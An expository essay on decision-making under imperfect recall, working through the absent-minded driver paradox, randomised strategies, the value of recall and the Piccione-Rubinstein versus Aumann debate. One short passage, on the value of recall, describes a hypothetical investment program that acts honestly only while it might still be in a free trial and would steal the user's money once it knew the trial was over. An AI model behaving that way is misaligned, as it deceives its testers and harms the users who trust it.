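# Decision-making by agents whose memory is erased between decisions

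## What it means to decide without memory

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent remembers what it has learned and done. Those who study imperfect recall drop that assumption and examine how an agent should choose when it has forgotten some of what it knew. Their standard example is a man driving home late at night who has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits. The exits look exactly alike, and he knows before he sets off that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another. If he plans to leave at any exit he meets, he leaves at the first and ends up in the wrong part of town. If he plans to keep driving, he passes both. To get home he must pass the first exit and leave at the second, but a fixed instruction of the form "when you see an exit, do this" makes him do the same thing at both.

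In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the absent-minded driver to revive the study of imperfect recall, which game theorists had studied little since the 1950s. Similar problems arise in philosophy, where a sleeper may wake more than once without knowing it, and in computer science, where a program may have only a few bits of memory.

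### What goes and what stays

It matters what kind of information an agent loses. It may lose a fact, such as which card it saw earlier. It may lose the record of its own actions, like someone who knows he locked either the front door or the back door but can't remember which. Or it may lose count of its decisions, like the driver, who does not know whether he has already made a choice.

*Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2021) makes finer distinctions between kinds of partial memory. An agent may remember only the latest items it observed, with or without the number of items that came before. It may instead remember how often each item appeared but not the order, so that after observing 1, 0, 1 it can narrow the past down to three sequences. If it remembers only that 0 and 1 both appeared, and knows that there were at most three items, eight sequences remain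 possible. An agent may also remember its own actions but forget the messages it received.

An agent can also forget its plan or the reasoning that led to it, and can lose either one without the other. Someone with a slip of paper reading "turn left" has the plan without the reasons, while someone who remembers the reasons can often work out the plan again. Remembering a plan can also help an agent infer other things it has forgotten. If the driver recalls that he resolved to leave at any exit, he can infer that this must be the first, because otherwise he would have left the road already. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) makes the general point that a plan may carry information beyond what the agent's memory of events supplies. Much of the literature assumes without discussion that the agent remembers its plan. Piccione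 and Rubinstein let their driver review his plan at the exit, and they list partial recall of a strategy among the matters that call for new models.

An agent whose memory is erased between decisions usually still has its goals and knows the structure of the whole problem, including the fact that it forgets. It can reason about which decision point it might be at, and it may also be able to randomize its choice.

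Piccione and Rubinstein stipulate that the agent may not use notes or any other external device to keep track of what it would otherwise forget. The driver may toss his coin at an exit, but he may not leave it on the dashboard afterwards as a sign that he has passed one. This is a strong assumption, because real people leave themselves such reminders all the time. It lets Piccione and Rubinstein take the memory loss as given and set aside the question of how much memory is worth acquiring.

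### Trees, information sets and recall

Game theorists draw such problems as a decision tree, a diagram of every possible sequence of choices and chance events with a payoff at the end of each. When the agent reaches a decision point, it may be unable to tell that point apart from certain others. Together, these points form an information set. The agent knows which set it is in, but not which point. Every point in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by the actions available.

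A gardener, for example, plants a box with either beans or peas. A week later, before anything has come up, the gardener gives it either bean feed or pea feed. The crop does well only if the feed matches the seeds. In the diagram below, bracketed letters stand for information sets.

```
(P) plant beans → (A) bean feed → good crop
                      pea feed  → poor crop
    plant peas  → (B) bean feed → poor crop
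                      pea feed  → good crop
```

This gardener remembers what she planted, so her two feeding decisions are in separate information sets. Her problem has perfect recall, a condition the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced in 1953. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, quote his explanation that the rules allow each player "to remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". More precisely, perfect recall depends on the agent's experience at a decision point, which is the sequence of information sets it has met and actions it has taken on the way there, ending with the set it is in now. A tree has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience.

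Now let the gardener forget what she planted. The branches stay where they were and only one letter changes.

```
(P) plant beans → (A) bean feed → good crop
                      pea feed  → poor crop
    plant peas  → (A) bean feed → poor crop
                      pea feed  → good crop
```

Set A now contains two points with different experiences, "P, plant beans, A" and "P, plant peas, A". The agent therefore has imperfect recall, which means that at some decision it lacks information it held earlier or a record of what it did. The example also fails Kuhn's own definition of perfect recall, which requires that any plan that can bring the agent to one point of an information set can bring it to every point of that set. It fails because a plan that begins with planting beans can lead only to the upper half of A.

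Forgetting a fact has the same effect. Suppose a supplier sends beans or peas at random, the gardener reads the label and decides how deep to plant, and by feeding time she has forgotten what the label said. Her feeding decisions for beans and peas are again in the same information set, although she had different experiences before reaching them. If the packet had no label, she would know just as little about the seeds at feeding time, but she would have forgotten nothing. The tree would then have perfect recall, as long as she remembered the planting depth. The definition distinguishes ignorance from forgetting by the information the agent had earlier.

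The driver's tree has a peculiarity that neither version of the gardener's has.

```
first exit (A) leave    → wrong part of town
               continue → second exit (A) leave    → home


continue → motel
```

The driver can reach the same information set twice on a single journey, so he cannot tell whether he has been there before. This kind of imperfect recall is called absentmindedness. His experience is just "A" at the first exit and "A, continue, A" at the second. The forgetful gardener, by contrast, knows that she is at the feeding stage. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger report a result that divides perfect recall into three independent conditions. Players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. The third condition fails for the driver, because the second exit may be the present or may still be to come.

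Kuhn's definition of a game excluded absentmindedness by requiring that no path through the tree cross an information set more than once. The mathematician John Isbell dropped this requirement in 1957, but some theorists still think the exclusion is right. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger hold that a game without perfect recall does not properly capture rational behaviour. They also object to absentmindedness in particular, because they think an agent's available actions should divide the possible histories between them, so that choosing one action rules out the histories that belong to the others. The history "pass the first exit, leave at the second" contains both of the driver's actions at his one information set. He would therefore consider a history possible at that set even though he could prevent it by declining either action.

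The complaint does show that "what I do at A" is an odd thing for the driver to reason about, because he may do it twice. It seems weaker as a reason to leave the subject alone, since a gap in memory is not an error of reasoning, and one can still ask what someone with such a gap ought to do. Battigalli and Generoso take roughly this view. They object to Kuhn's phrase about what the rules allow, because it is hard to see how the rules of a game could stop anyone from remembering. Two amateurs playing chess at home have only their memories of the earlier moves, while players on a website have a complete log. An information set in a game tree does not show whether an agent never received some information or received it and forgot it.

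Their remedy is to describe separately what the agent receives and what he retains. At each exit the driver receives the same message, that he is at a crossing. By the second exit he has received it twice, with a decision to continue in between, so a driver with a perfect memory could tell the two exits apart. This driver confuses them because he retains only the last message. Absentmindedness then looks like a fairly ordinary human limitation. Piccione and Rubinstein add that a driver could confuse exits even if his memory didn't fail. At the seventeenth exit, he might have a perfect picture of every earlier one and still be unable to infer from the pictures that this is the seventeenth.

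All of this concerns missing information. False memories are a further problem, because an agent that misremembers may rule out the decision point it is actually at. An ordinary information set cannot represent this, since it always includes the agent's actual decision point.

### Plans and coins

A plan, also called a policy or strategy, assigns each information set an action, or a probability for each action. It cannot assign different actions to two points in the same set, because the agent cannot tell which one it is at. This restriction prevents the driver from getting home with any plan that doesn't randomize.

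An agent with a coin can randomise in two ways. It can use fresh randomisation, making a new, independent random draw at every decision, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy. Or it can use a single draw at the outset that fixes all later actions, which they call a mixed strategy. With perfect recall, the choice between the two makes no difference. Foo and Schipper state Kuhn's theorem: a game has perfect recall if and only if, for every single-draw plan, there is a plan with fresh randomisation that reaches each point of the tree with the same probabilities. Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits Kuhn with proving that perfect recall is sufficient for this and proves that it is also necessary.

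For forgetful agents, randomizing once in advance and randomizing afresh at each decision can give different results, and either can be the better method. Suppose the gardener who forgets wants to grow beans and peas equally often. A single coin toss before planting can decide both the seed and the feed, so they always match. If she tosses a fair coin at planting and another at feeding, they match half the time. A single draw doesn't help the driver, because it can only pick between "always leave" and "always continue", and neither takes him home. A fresh toss of a fair coin at each exit gives "continue, then leave" one time in four, and some plan of this type is better for him than any fixed one.

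A single draw also needs more memory than the definition implies. The result of the toss has to be available at the later decision, and a gardener who cannot remember the beans may well have forgotten the toss too. Randomising afresh at each decision requires only the probabilities, which are part of the plan.

A lapse of memory can be interpreted as a failure of communication within an organisation, where no individual forgets anything. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this interpretation to Isbell's 1957 paper. The decision maker is an organisation of people who share one goal and act at different moments. Head office gives each of them instructions beforehand, and these instructions together form the organisation's plan. The organisation has imperfect recall if its people cannot pass on what they know, or if head office has to keep the instructions so simple that the same one covers several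 situations. In 1952 Thompson had given a similar reason for studying fresh randomisation, namely that a "player" may be a team whose members can neither settle on a common strategy between plays nor communicate adequately during one. This interpretation makes it easier to accept that one "agent" might not know what it has just done, but it assumes that everyone still has their instructions.

### The planning stage and the action stage

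The planning stage is the time before the first decision, and the action stage is the time when the agent makes a decision. An ex ante optimal plan has the highest expected payoff as judged at the planning stage. With perfect recall, it makes no practical difference whether the agent decides everything in advance or decides each thing as it comes up, because a plan that was best at the outset remains best while the agent carries it out.

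Imperfect recall can break this agreement, even without absentmindedness. In one of the trees that Piccione and Rubinstein examine, the agent learns the result of a chance event and chooses whether to stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result and then faces a last choice. The best plan is to stop after the first of two possible results, go on after the second, and make the last choice that suits the second. But an agent that has just seen the first result would rather go on and make the opposite last choice. It can do so only if a decision it makes now will still bind it after it has forgotten the result. The tree does not show whether this is so, because an information set may be a point where the agent decides or one where it only carries out an earlier decision. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that a model of a forgetful agent has to specify which.

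If the agent does decide at the action stage, it needs a view of how its present choice bears on its other choices. For example, an agent might enter the same room twice and press a red or a green button each time, without remembering on either visit whether there has been another. It gets 3 if it presses red both times, 1 if it presses green both times, and nothing if it presses one of each.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed what the act does not cause. Pressing a button on one visit does not affect the press on the other, since no memory or other trace connects them. If the agent expects to press green on the other visit, then red now would yield nothing and green would yield 1, so it presses green. If it expects to press red, it presses red. Either habit is therefore stable, although one yields three times as much as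 the other. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the causal reasoner as asking whether it would gain by deviating "just this one time" while following its plan everywhere else.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what an agent should expect given that it does the act, including what the act indicates about its other choices. The agent can't tell the two visits apart and reasons the same way on both, so pressing red is strong evidence that it also presses red on the other visit, and likewise for green. An agent that is nearly certain its presses match expects about 3 from pressing red and about 1 from pressing green, so it presses red whatever habit it started with.

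Piccione and Rubinstein describe two assumptions close to these, without using either name. Under the first, an agent at an information set assumes that its behaviour at any other occurrence of that set is fixed, whatever it does now. Under the second, it expects that whatever rule it adopts now, it will also adopt at the other occurrence. They find both somewhat intuitive but think neither is universally valid.

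## The absent-minded driver before the journey: a plan that uses coin tosses

The driver is sitting in a bar and must choose a plan before he leaves. Piccione and Rubinstein give him a payoff of 0 for taking the first exit, which leads to the wrong part of town, 4 for taking the second, which leads home, and 1 for passing both and ending up at a motel.

Without a coin he has only two plans. Always leaving gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he should always continue and end up at the motel. Suppose instead that he tosses a fair coin at every exit and leaves on heads. Half the time he leaves at the first exit, a quarter of the time he gets home, and a quarter of the time he ends up at the motel. His expected payoff is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25, which is already more than the 1 he gets by always continuing.

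A biased coin does better still. Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit. It has to be the same at both exits, since he can't tell them apart. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore

U(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it, so the curve peaks at p = 2/3, where U = 4/3. The ex ante optimal plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, for example by rolling a die and leaving on a one or a two.

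| Plan | Wrong part of town | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |

The best plan gets him home slightly less often than the fair coin does, but it has a higher average payoff because he ends up in the wrong part of town less often and at the motel, which has some value, more often.

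He doesn't need a very accurate coin. His expected payoff can also be written as 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so a small error in p lowers it very little, and any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 beats driving to the motel for certain. Randomising helps him because home is worth more than twice as much to him as the motel. If the motel were worth 2, his expected payoff would be 4p − 2p², which keeps rising until p = 1, so he would not need a coin.

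When he reaches an exit he may find a reason to change the plan, but from the bar he cannot do better than 4/3.

### Why the coin has to be tossed again

Tossing a coin doesn't normally improve a decision. Someone who tosses a coin to choose once between a prize of 0 and a prize of 1 can expect some average of the two, which can't exceed 1. The driver's two fixed plans are also worth 0 and 1, but he can expect 4/3 if he makes a new toss at each decision. The tosses sometimes make him continue and then leave, which neither fixed plan can do, so his expected payoff isn't an average of theirs.

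If the driver tosses once in the bar and obeys the result all night, he can't do better than the best fixed plan. Suppose he draws "always leave" with probability q and "always continue" otherwise. His expected payoff is then 1 − q, which is at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point about every decision problem with a single agent, because a single draw only produces a lottery over the results of fixed plans.

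Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, give a starker version called the D.U.I. game. The road is the same, but the player wins only by leaving at the second exit. Every plan based on a single draw always loses, while tossing a fair coin at each exit wins one time in four. They point out that ordinary software uses both methods. In one IPv6 protocol, a computer draws a random number at the start to give itself a network address, then keeps that address. Under the secure shell protocol, used for encrypted connections, it has to draw a new session key every hour or every gigabyte.

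The driver could also combine the two methods by picking one of several biased coins at random in the bar and tossing that coin at every exit. This gains him nothing, because his expected payoff is then an average of the values of U for the different coins, and none of those exceeds 4/3. It also doesn't remove the need for fresh tosses. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, show that no finite set of coins is enough to imitate every possible bias. A driver who leaves with probability x at each exit is 1/(1 − x) times as likely to leave at the first exit as at the second. If x is smaller than the probability of "leave" for every coin in the set that can land that way, this ratio is closer to 1 than any random choice from the set can make it.

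The need for fresh tosses matters in practice when a computer replaces the coin. Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the driver's gadget restarts from the same seed at each exit, it produces the same number, and he does the same thing both times. In effect, the only random draw was the choice of seed. If he uses the gadget to continue with probability 2/3 and the seed is arbitrary, his expected payoff is only 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. He would do better to ignore the gadget and always continue, which takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1.

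A pseudorandom generator can replace the coin if it keeps running between the exits. Unlike a coin, it has to store its place in the sequence, which is a record of the past even if the driver can't read it. If he could read it, he would know which exit he was at.

The plan also assumes that the driver has a random device. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to commentators on the problem in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, say that it is "not at all obvious" that such devices are available. They think that a theory of rational choice should also cover an agent without one. The best plan for such a driver is still to drive on to the motel.

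### When a fixed plan is enough

Plenty of forgetful agents have no use for a coin. John Isbell worked out in 1957 which ones do. As Hillas and Kvasov explain, he called games with absentmindedness nonlinear and all others linear. For a single decision maker, his result has two halves:

- Without absentmindedness, for every plan with fresh randomisation there is a fixed plan that pays at least as much.
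- With absentmindedness, one can always choose payoffs for the same tree and information sets so that some plan with fresh randomisation pays strictly more than every fixed plan.

The first half of Piccione and Rubinstein's short proof starts with any randomised plan and considers one information set. Since no path crosses the set twice, the probability of reaching any given endpoint contains at most one factor from that set. If the rest of the plan stays unchanged, the expected payoff is therefore an average of one number per action, weighted by the probability of each action, plus a constant for the paths that miss the set. Always choosing the action with the highest number can't lower this payoff. Repeating this step at each information set in turn, and recalculating the numbers each time, gives a fixed plan at least as good as the original.

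The gardener who forgets what she planted illustrates this. Let a good crop be worth 1 and a poor one 0, and let her plant beans with probability s and give bean feed with probability f. Her expected payoff is sf + (1 − s)(1 − f). Suppose she starts with s = 0.5 and f = 0.6, which gives her a good crop half the time. With f held at 0.6, planting beans gives an expected payoff of 0.6 and planting peas gives 0.4, so she should always plant beans. Her payoff then equals f, so she should always give bean feed. She now gets a good crop every time, just as she would if she remembered what she planted.

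The same procedure fails for the driver because his one probability counts twice on the way to the motel. His payoff therefore contains a p² term and can peak somewhere between 0 and 1. Tewolde and colleagues note that the expected payoff is always a polynomial in the plan's probabilities, and that absentmindedness introduces higher powers of the probabilities at a single information set. In one of their examples, the road has three exits. Leaving at the third yields 10, driving past all three yields 1, and leaving earlier yields nothing. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p) + p³, which peaks at p = 20/27 with a value of about 1.83. The best fixed plan yields 1.

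The second half of Isbell's result is easier to prove. If a path can cross an information set twice, and the agent has at least two actions there, then some path takes one action at the first crossing and a different one at the second. If the end of such a path has a payoff of 1 and every other end has a payoff of 0, no fixed plan can reach the 1, because a fixed plan takes the same action at both crossings. A plan that gives every action some chance sometimes reaches it. This proves only that coin tosses help for some payoffs. For example, the driver with the more valuable motel is also absent-minded, but he does best without a coin.

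An agent without absentmindedness can roll all its dice before it starts. It rolls one die for each information set and writes the results down as a fixed plan. Since it will use each result at most once, every outcome has the same probability as if it had rolled along the way. Hillas and Kvasov credit Isbell with the formal proof that, without absentmindedness, a single draw among fixed plans can reproduce any plan with fresh randomisation. Such a draw can't beat the best fixed plan, so fresh rolls can't either. The driver can't prepare like this, because he would need two results for one information set and wouldn't know which to use.

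### Longer roads

Two exits make the problem look milder than it is. It is also easier to believe that a driver has lost count at something like Piccione and Rubinstein's seventeenth exit. Suppose that only exit n pays, that it pays 1, and that everywhere else pays 0. The driver has to continue n − 1 times and then leave, so he succeeds with probability

pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is zero when (n − 1)(1 − p) = p, which gives p = (n − 1)/n. He should leave with probability 1/n at each exit.

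| Exit that pays | Best probability of continuing | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 4/5 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 9/10 | 3.9% |
| 17 | 16/17 | 2.2% |

With 17 exits, he reaches the right one about 38% of the time and takes it only one time in 17 when he does, whereas a driver who could count the exits would take the right one every time.

The best p is the share of "continue" among the actions he needs, which is sixteen out of seventeen. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for any tree without chance events. To reach a particular endpoint, the agent should choose each action at an information set with a probability equal to its share of the actions the path requires there. The chance of success depends on how mixed the required actions are. In the paper's worst case, a man called Lenny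 has to choose left or right n times, with his memory reset before each choice. He wins only if he chooses left for the first half and right for the second, and any mistake ends the game. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which wins with probability 1/2ⁿ. For 16 rounds that is one chance in 65,536, whereas a driver looking for the sixteenth exit succeeds about 2.4% of the time.

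Lenny's coin is good at producing the right proportion of lefts and rights. If eight of each in any order were enough to win, it would succeed about one time in five. But it can't put the lefts first, which would require knowing how far he had got. Randomness can therefore partly replace memory, but it does this much better when the agent needs a certain mix of actions than when it needs them in a certain order.

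Randomness can sometimes replace memory almost entirely. Many encryption schemes need a different number for each message. A program can keep a counter, or it can draw a long random number each time without keeping a record of earlier ones. The random number has to be longer than the counter to make accidental repeats unlikely, but it is safer if someone might restore the machine to an earlier state, because the counter would then repeat numbers.

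Cristau and colleagues discuss a game with an opponent in which a coin can replace counting almost perfectly. Eve has one snowball, and Adam must eventually run past her. He loses if she throws at the moment he runs, or if he never runs and she never throws. With a good memory, he could pick a random moment in advance and count down to it. Without one, he can run with a small probability ε at each moment and win with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever Eve does. The coin probably helps Adam much more than it helps the driver because Adam can run at almost any moment, while the driver has to leave at one particular exit.

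Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier (2020) study this trade-off between memory and randomisation in shortest-path games, where one player tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost and the other tries to raise that cost. In one of their examples, the best achievable cost is −10. A player without memory can get within any ε > 0 of it by making one of his moves with probability 1 − ε/10, but never achieves it exactly.

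### What a memory would be worth

Berker and colleagues measure what an agent loses by forgetting. They define the value of recall as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. With optimal play in both cases, the driver's value of recall is 4 divided by 4/3, which is 3. He would need only one stored bit, recording whether he had already passed an exit, to collect the full 4. The ratio has no upper limit. It is about 45 for the driver who needs the seventeenth exit and 65,536 for Lenny with 16 rounds.

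The comparison restores only what the agent once knew or did. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, a forgetful agent can expect a payoff of 2/3, the same agent with perfect recall can expect 3/2, and an agent that also learns the result of a chance event can expect 2. Berker and colleagues don't count the increase from 3/2 to 2 as part of the value of recall, because it comes from information the agent never had.

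For an agent acting alone and playing as well as possible, they show that forgetting can reduce the agent's payoff only if the agent is absent-minded or the tree has chance events. Otherwise the value of recall is exactly 1, as it is for the gardener who chose her own seeds and could decide always to grow beans. If a supplier picks the seeds at random, and by feeding time she has forgotten everything about the planting, she matches the feed to the seeds only half the time, so her value of recall is 2. By Isbell's result, tossing a coin doesn't help her, because she is never absent-minded.

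Berker and colleagues also give an upper limit on the damage from absentmindedness in trees without chance events. The limit is the best payoff in the tree divided by the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee from a single endpoint. If the driver aims for home with a fair coin, home contributes ¼ × 4 = 1 to his expected payoff. Aiming for the motel also gives 1, so the limit is 4. The actual ratio of the best payoff to his best expected payoff is 3, because the 2/3 plan draws expected payoff from both home and the motel. In Lenny's game, where only one endpoint pays, the actual ratio equals the limit.

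A weakness of this measure is that, as a ratio, it depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 100 to each of the driver's payoffs would not change his decisions, but his value of recall would fall from 3 to about 1.03. The ratio is most meaningful when 0 stands for a definite outcome, such as failing to reach the goal, as it does on the longer road and in Lenny's game.

A better memory can't hurt an agent that acts alone and plans well, because the agent can always ignore what it remembers, but it can hurt when other people respond to what the agent remembers. Berker and colleagues describe an investment program that Alice tests in a free trial before trusting it with her money. If the program can't tell whether the trial is over, it does best to behave honestly throughout, since cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both gain. A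 program with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial and then steal her money. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't invest, and both end up worse off.

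## The driver at an exit: why he may want to change the plan

Suppose first that the driver has no coin and has set off intending to continue at every exit. This plan takes him past both exits every night, so when he comes to one, he has no reason to think it is the first rather than the second, and he gives each a probability of 1/2. If he leaves here, he has an even chance of getting home, which is worth ½ × 4 = 2. If he keeps to the plan, he gets to the motel, which is worth only 1, so he would rather leave.

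Yet he has learned nothing unexpected. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and he wants the same things as before. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict. One is that someone who has chosen the best plan needn't check it again unless his information or preferences change. The other is that he should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff given what he now believes.

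Taking this reasoning further doesn't lead the driver to a stable decision. If he is the sort of driver who leaves at exits, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first. Leaving here would take him to the wrong part of town, so he should continue. But if he is the sort of driver who continues, this may well be the second exit, and he should leave.

### The same doubt with a coin

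Randomizing makes the conflict less stark but doesn't remove it. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, then on nine typical nights he leaves at the first exit three times, gets home twice, and ends up at the motel four times. He sees the first exit nine times and the second six times, so 9/15 of the exits he sees are first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein define his belief that he is at the first exit as this long-run proportion, 0.6.

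Now let him consider switching to a different coin, one that makes him continue with probability p, both here and at any exit still to come. If he is at the first exit, the new coin is worth 4p − 3p², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, he has only one toss left, which is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by his beliefs gives

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

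The slope is 1.2 − 3.6p, so the best p is 1/3, which is worth 1.8. Keeping p = 2/3 is worth 1.6. He prefers the smaller p because he thinks there is a 40% chance that he is at the second exit, where he would like to leave for certain.

But if he acts on this reasoning, he does so at the first exit he reaches. He then drives the whole road with p = 1/3, and by the formula from the bar his average payoff is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. The change seemed to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, but it lowers his nightly average from 4/3 to 1, which he could get by always driving to the motel. His mistake was that he evaluated the new rule using beliefs that fit the old one. A driver who revises this way reaches the second exit on only one night in three, so when he sees an exit he should be 75% confident that it is the first.

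He can correct the belief and recalculate. If a is his probability of being at the first exit, Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for the best new probability of continuing, p, is (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero if that is negative. A driver who currently plans to continue with probability q reaches the first exit every night and the second on a fraction q of nights, so a = 1/(1 + q). Substituting this into the formula gives a best new p of 2/3 − q/2.

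| Current probability of continuing | Worth in the bar | Belief that this is the first exit | Best revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1/2 |

A driver who started from 2/3 and kept revising would go to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, with each step half as long as the last, and would close in on 4/9. This is the only plan that survives the test, because q = 2/3 − q/2 has the single solution q = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only time-consistent plan and describe it as leaving with probability 5/9. (In their later reply to commentators they give 5/9 once as the probability of leaving and once as the probability of continuing, but the formula supports leaving.)

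The plan is worth 32/27 in the bar, or about 1.19, which is less than tossing a fair coin and 4/27 less than the best plan. So a driver could avoid ever wanting to change his mind, but only by setting out with a worse plan, so this kind of consistency seems an odd thing to aim for.

The test also assumes that the driver can now bind himself to a rule for the whole remaining road, since it compares only such rules. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that he would be naive to count on the new rule lasting if he knows he may revise it at the next exit. A driver who instead treats whatever rule he adopts now as evidence of what he did at any earlier exit gets yet another answer, which is to continue with a probability of about 0.53.

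The trouble also arises when the best plan does not require tossing a coin. In another of their examples, an agent faces the same choice between left and right up to twice, cannot tell the occasions apart, and then faces a last choice that it can recognise. Going left all three times yields 1, going left, right and right yields 3, and every other route yields nothing. The best plan is always to go left, even for an agent that may randomise. Once it reaches the repeated choice, it thinks it is equally likely to be there for the first or the second time. If this is the second time, going right now and right again at the end would yield 3, so switching to "right" seems to be worth 1.5, compared with 1 for following the plan.

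### Changing one decision at a time

The journal that published the paradox in 1997 printed a set of replies alongside it. In one of them, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) call the example provocative and worth having, but deny that it contains any paradox or inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine his action only there, and not at the other exit, "where he isn't" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's answer). He knows that the same reasoning will apply at both exits, but because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out.

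On this view he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed and ask whether he gains by changing only what he does now. Suppose his plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit. If he leaves, he gets home only if this is the second exit, so leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second and follows his plan there, which is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to change the plan.

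A plan that passes this test is a one-off-deviation equilibrium: the agent cannot improve it by changing only its present action. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described the test in their original paper as modified multiself consistency, and thanked Aumann for discussions that helped shape it. Aumann and colleagues call it action-optimality.

Suppose the driver usually continues with probability p and is deciding only what to do this time. Leaving now is worth 4p/(1 + p), and continuing now is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal only at p = 2/3, which is the ex ante optimal plan, so that is the only plan he has no reason to change. If he usually continues more often than that, he should leave this time, and if less often, he should continue. The time-consistent plan of 4/9 therefore fails, since a driver following it would gain by continuing this time.

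This result agrees with the plan from the bar because both depend on the slope of the driver's payoff curve in the bar. The advantage of continuing over leaving at an exit is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where the numerator is that slope and the denominator is the average number of exits he sees in a night. A slight increase in p affects the night's payoff only through its effect at each exit he visits, so when the curve is flat, a one-off change can't gain him anything. Piccione and Rubinstein use the same idea to prove that in any decision problem of this kind, every ex ante optimal plan is a one-off-deviation equilibrium. The converse doesn't hold. For the agent with the red and green buttons, always pressing green is a one-off-deviation equilibrium, but it yields a third of the payoff from always pressing red.

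The proof assumes that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a counter-example in which a plan that is best in advance fails the action-stage test. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a kind of driver whom standard information sets can't describe, because he would recognise the first exit but at the second couldn't tell which one he had reached.

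The result also depends on how the driver assigns probabilities to the exits. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss another rule, which they also find reasonable, that divides the probability of each possible journey equally among the exits on it. Under the 2/3 plan, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 is split evenly between the two exits, so his probability of being at the first exit is 2/3. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 4/3, and continuing has an expected payoff of 5/3. A driver who combined these beliefs with the one-off test would therefore choose to continue instead of randomizing.

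The one-off test doesn't help a driver who can't randomize, because neither of his two plans passes it. If he always continues, leaving just this once has an expected payoff of 2, against 1 for keeping to the plan. If he always leaves, he knows that he is at the first exit, and continuing just this once would get him home for a payoff of 4. Yet always continuing is clearly the better plan when he chooses in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein stress this case and say the example is most paradoxical there. I think they are right to stress it, and a good answer for drivers who can randomize doesn't resolve it.

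Piccione and Rubinstein's main answer to Aumann and colleagues is that the assumptions are plausible but not compulsory. Aumann and colleagues had said that it would take something like a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver's present choice to affect what he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what psychic process could convince him that a change of mind now is a single event, and no sign of what he will do later, when he knows that he will meet exactly the same circumstances again. They also describe a device that would let him control what happens at the later exit. Each time he reaches an exit, a program works out the rational coin. He can then type Y to accept the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability p\*, here and at every later exit, without asking him again.

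Suppose the program recommends 2/3 and the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. By the earlier formula, N is worth 1.6 + 1.2p\* − 1.8p\*², which beats 1.6 whenever p\* lies between 0 and 2/3. Only a program that recommends 4/9 never gives him a reason to type N. The device answers the complaint that nobody could control a later exit from an earlier one, but the result depends heavily on the driver's belief about what he typed before. If he is disposed to type N, he will see the question only at the first exit, because N removes it from then on. When he sees the question, he can therefore infer that he is at the first exit, where no p\* is better than 2/3. So he should type Y, and his reasoning is circular in the same way as that of the driver without a coin.

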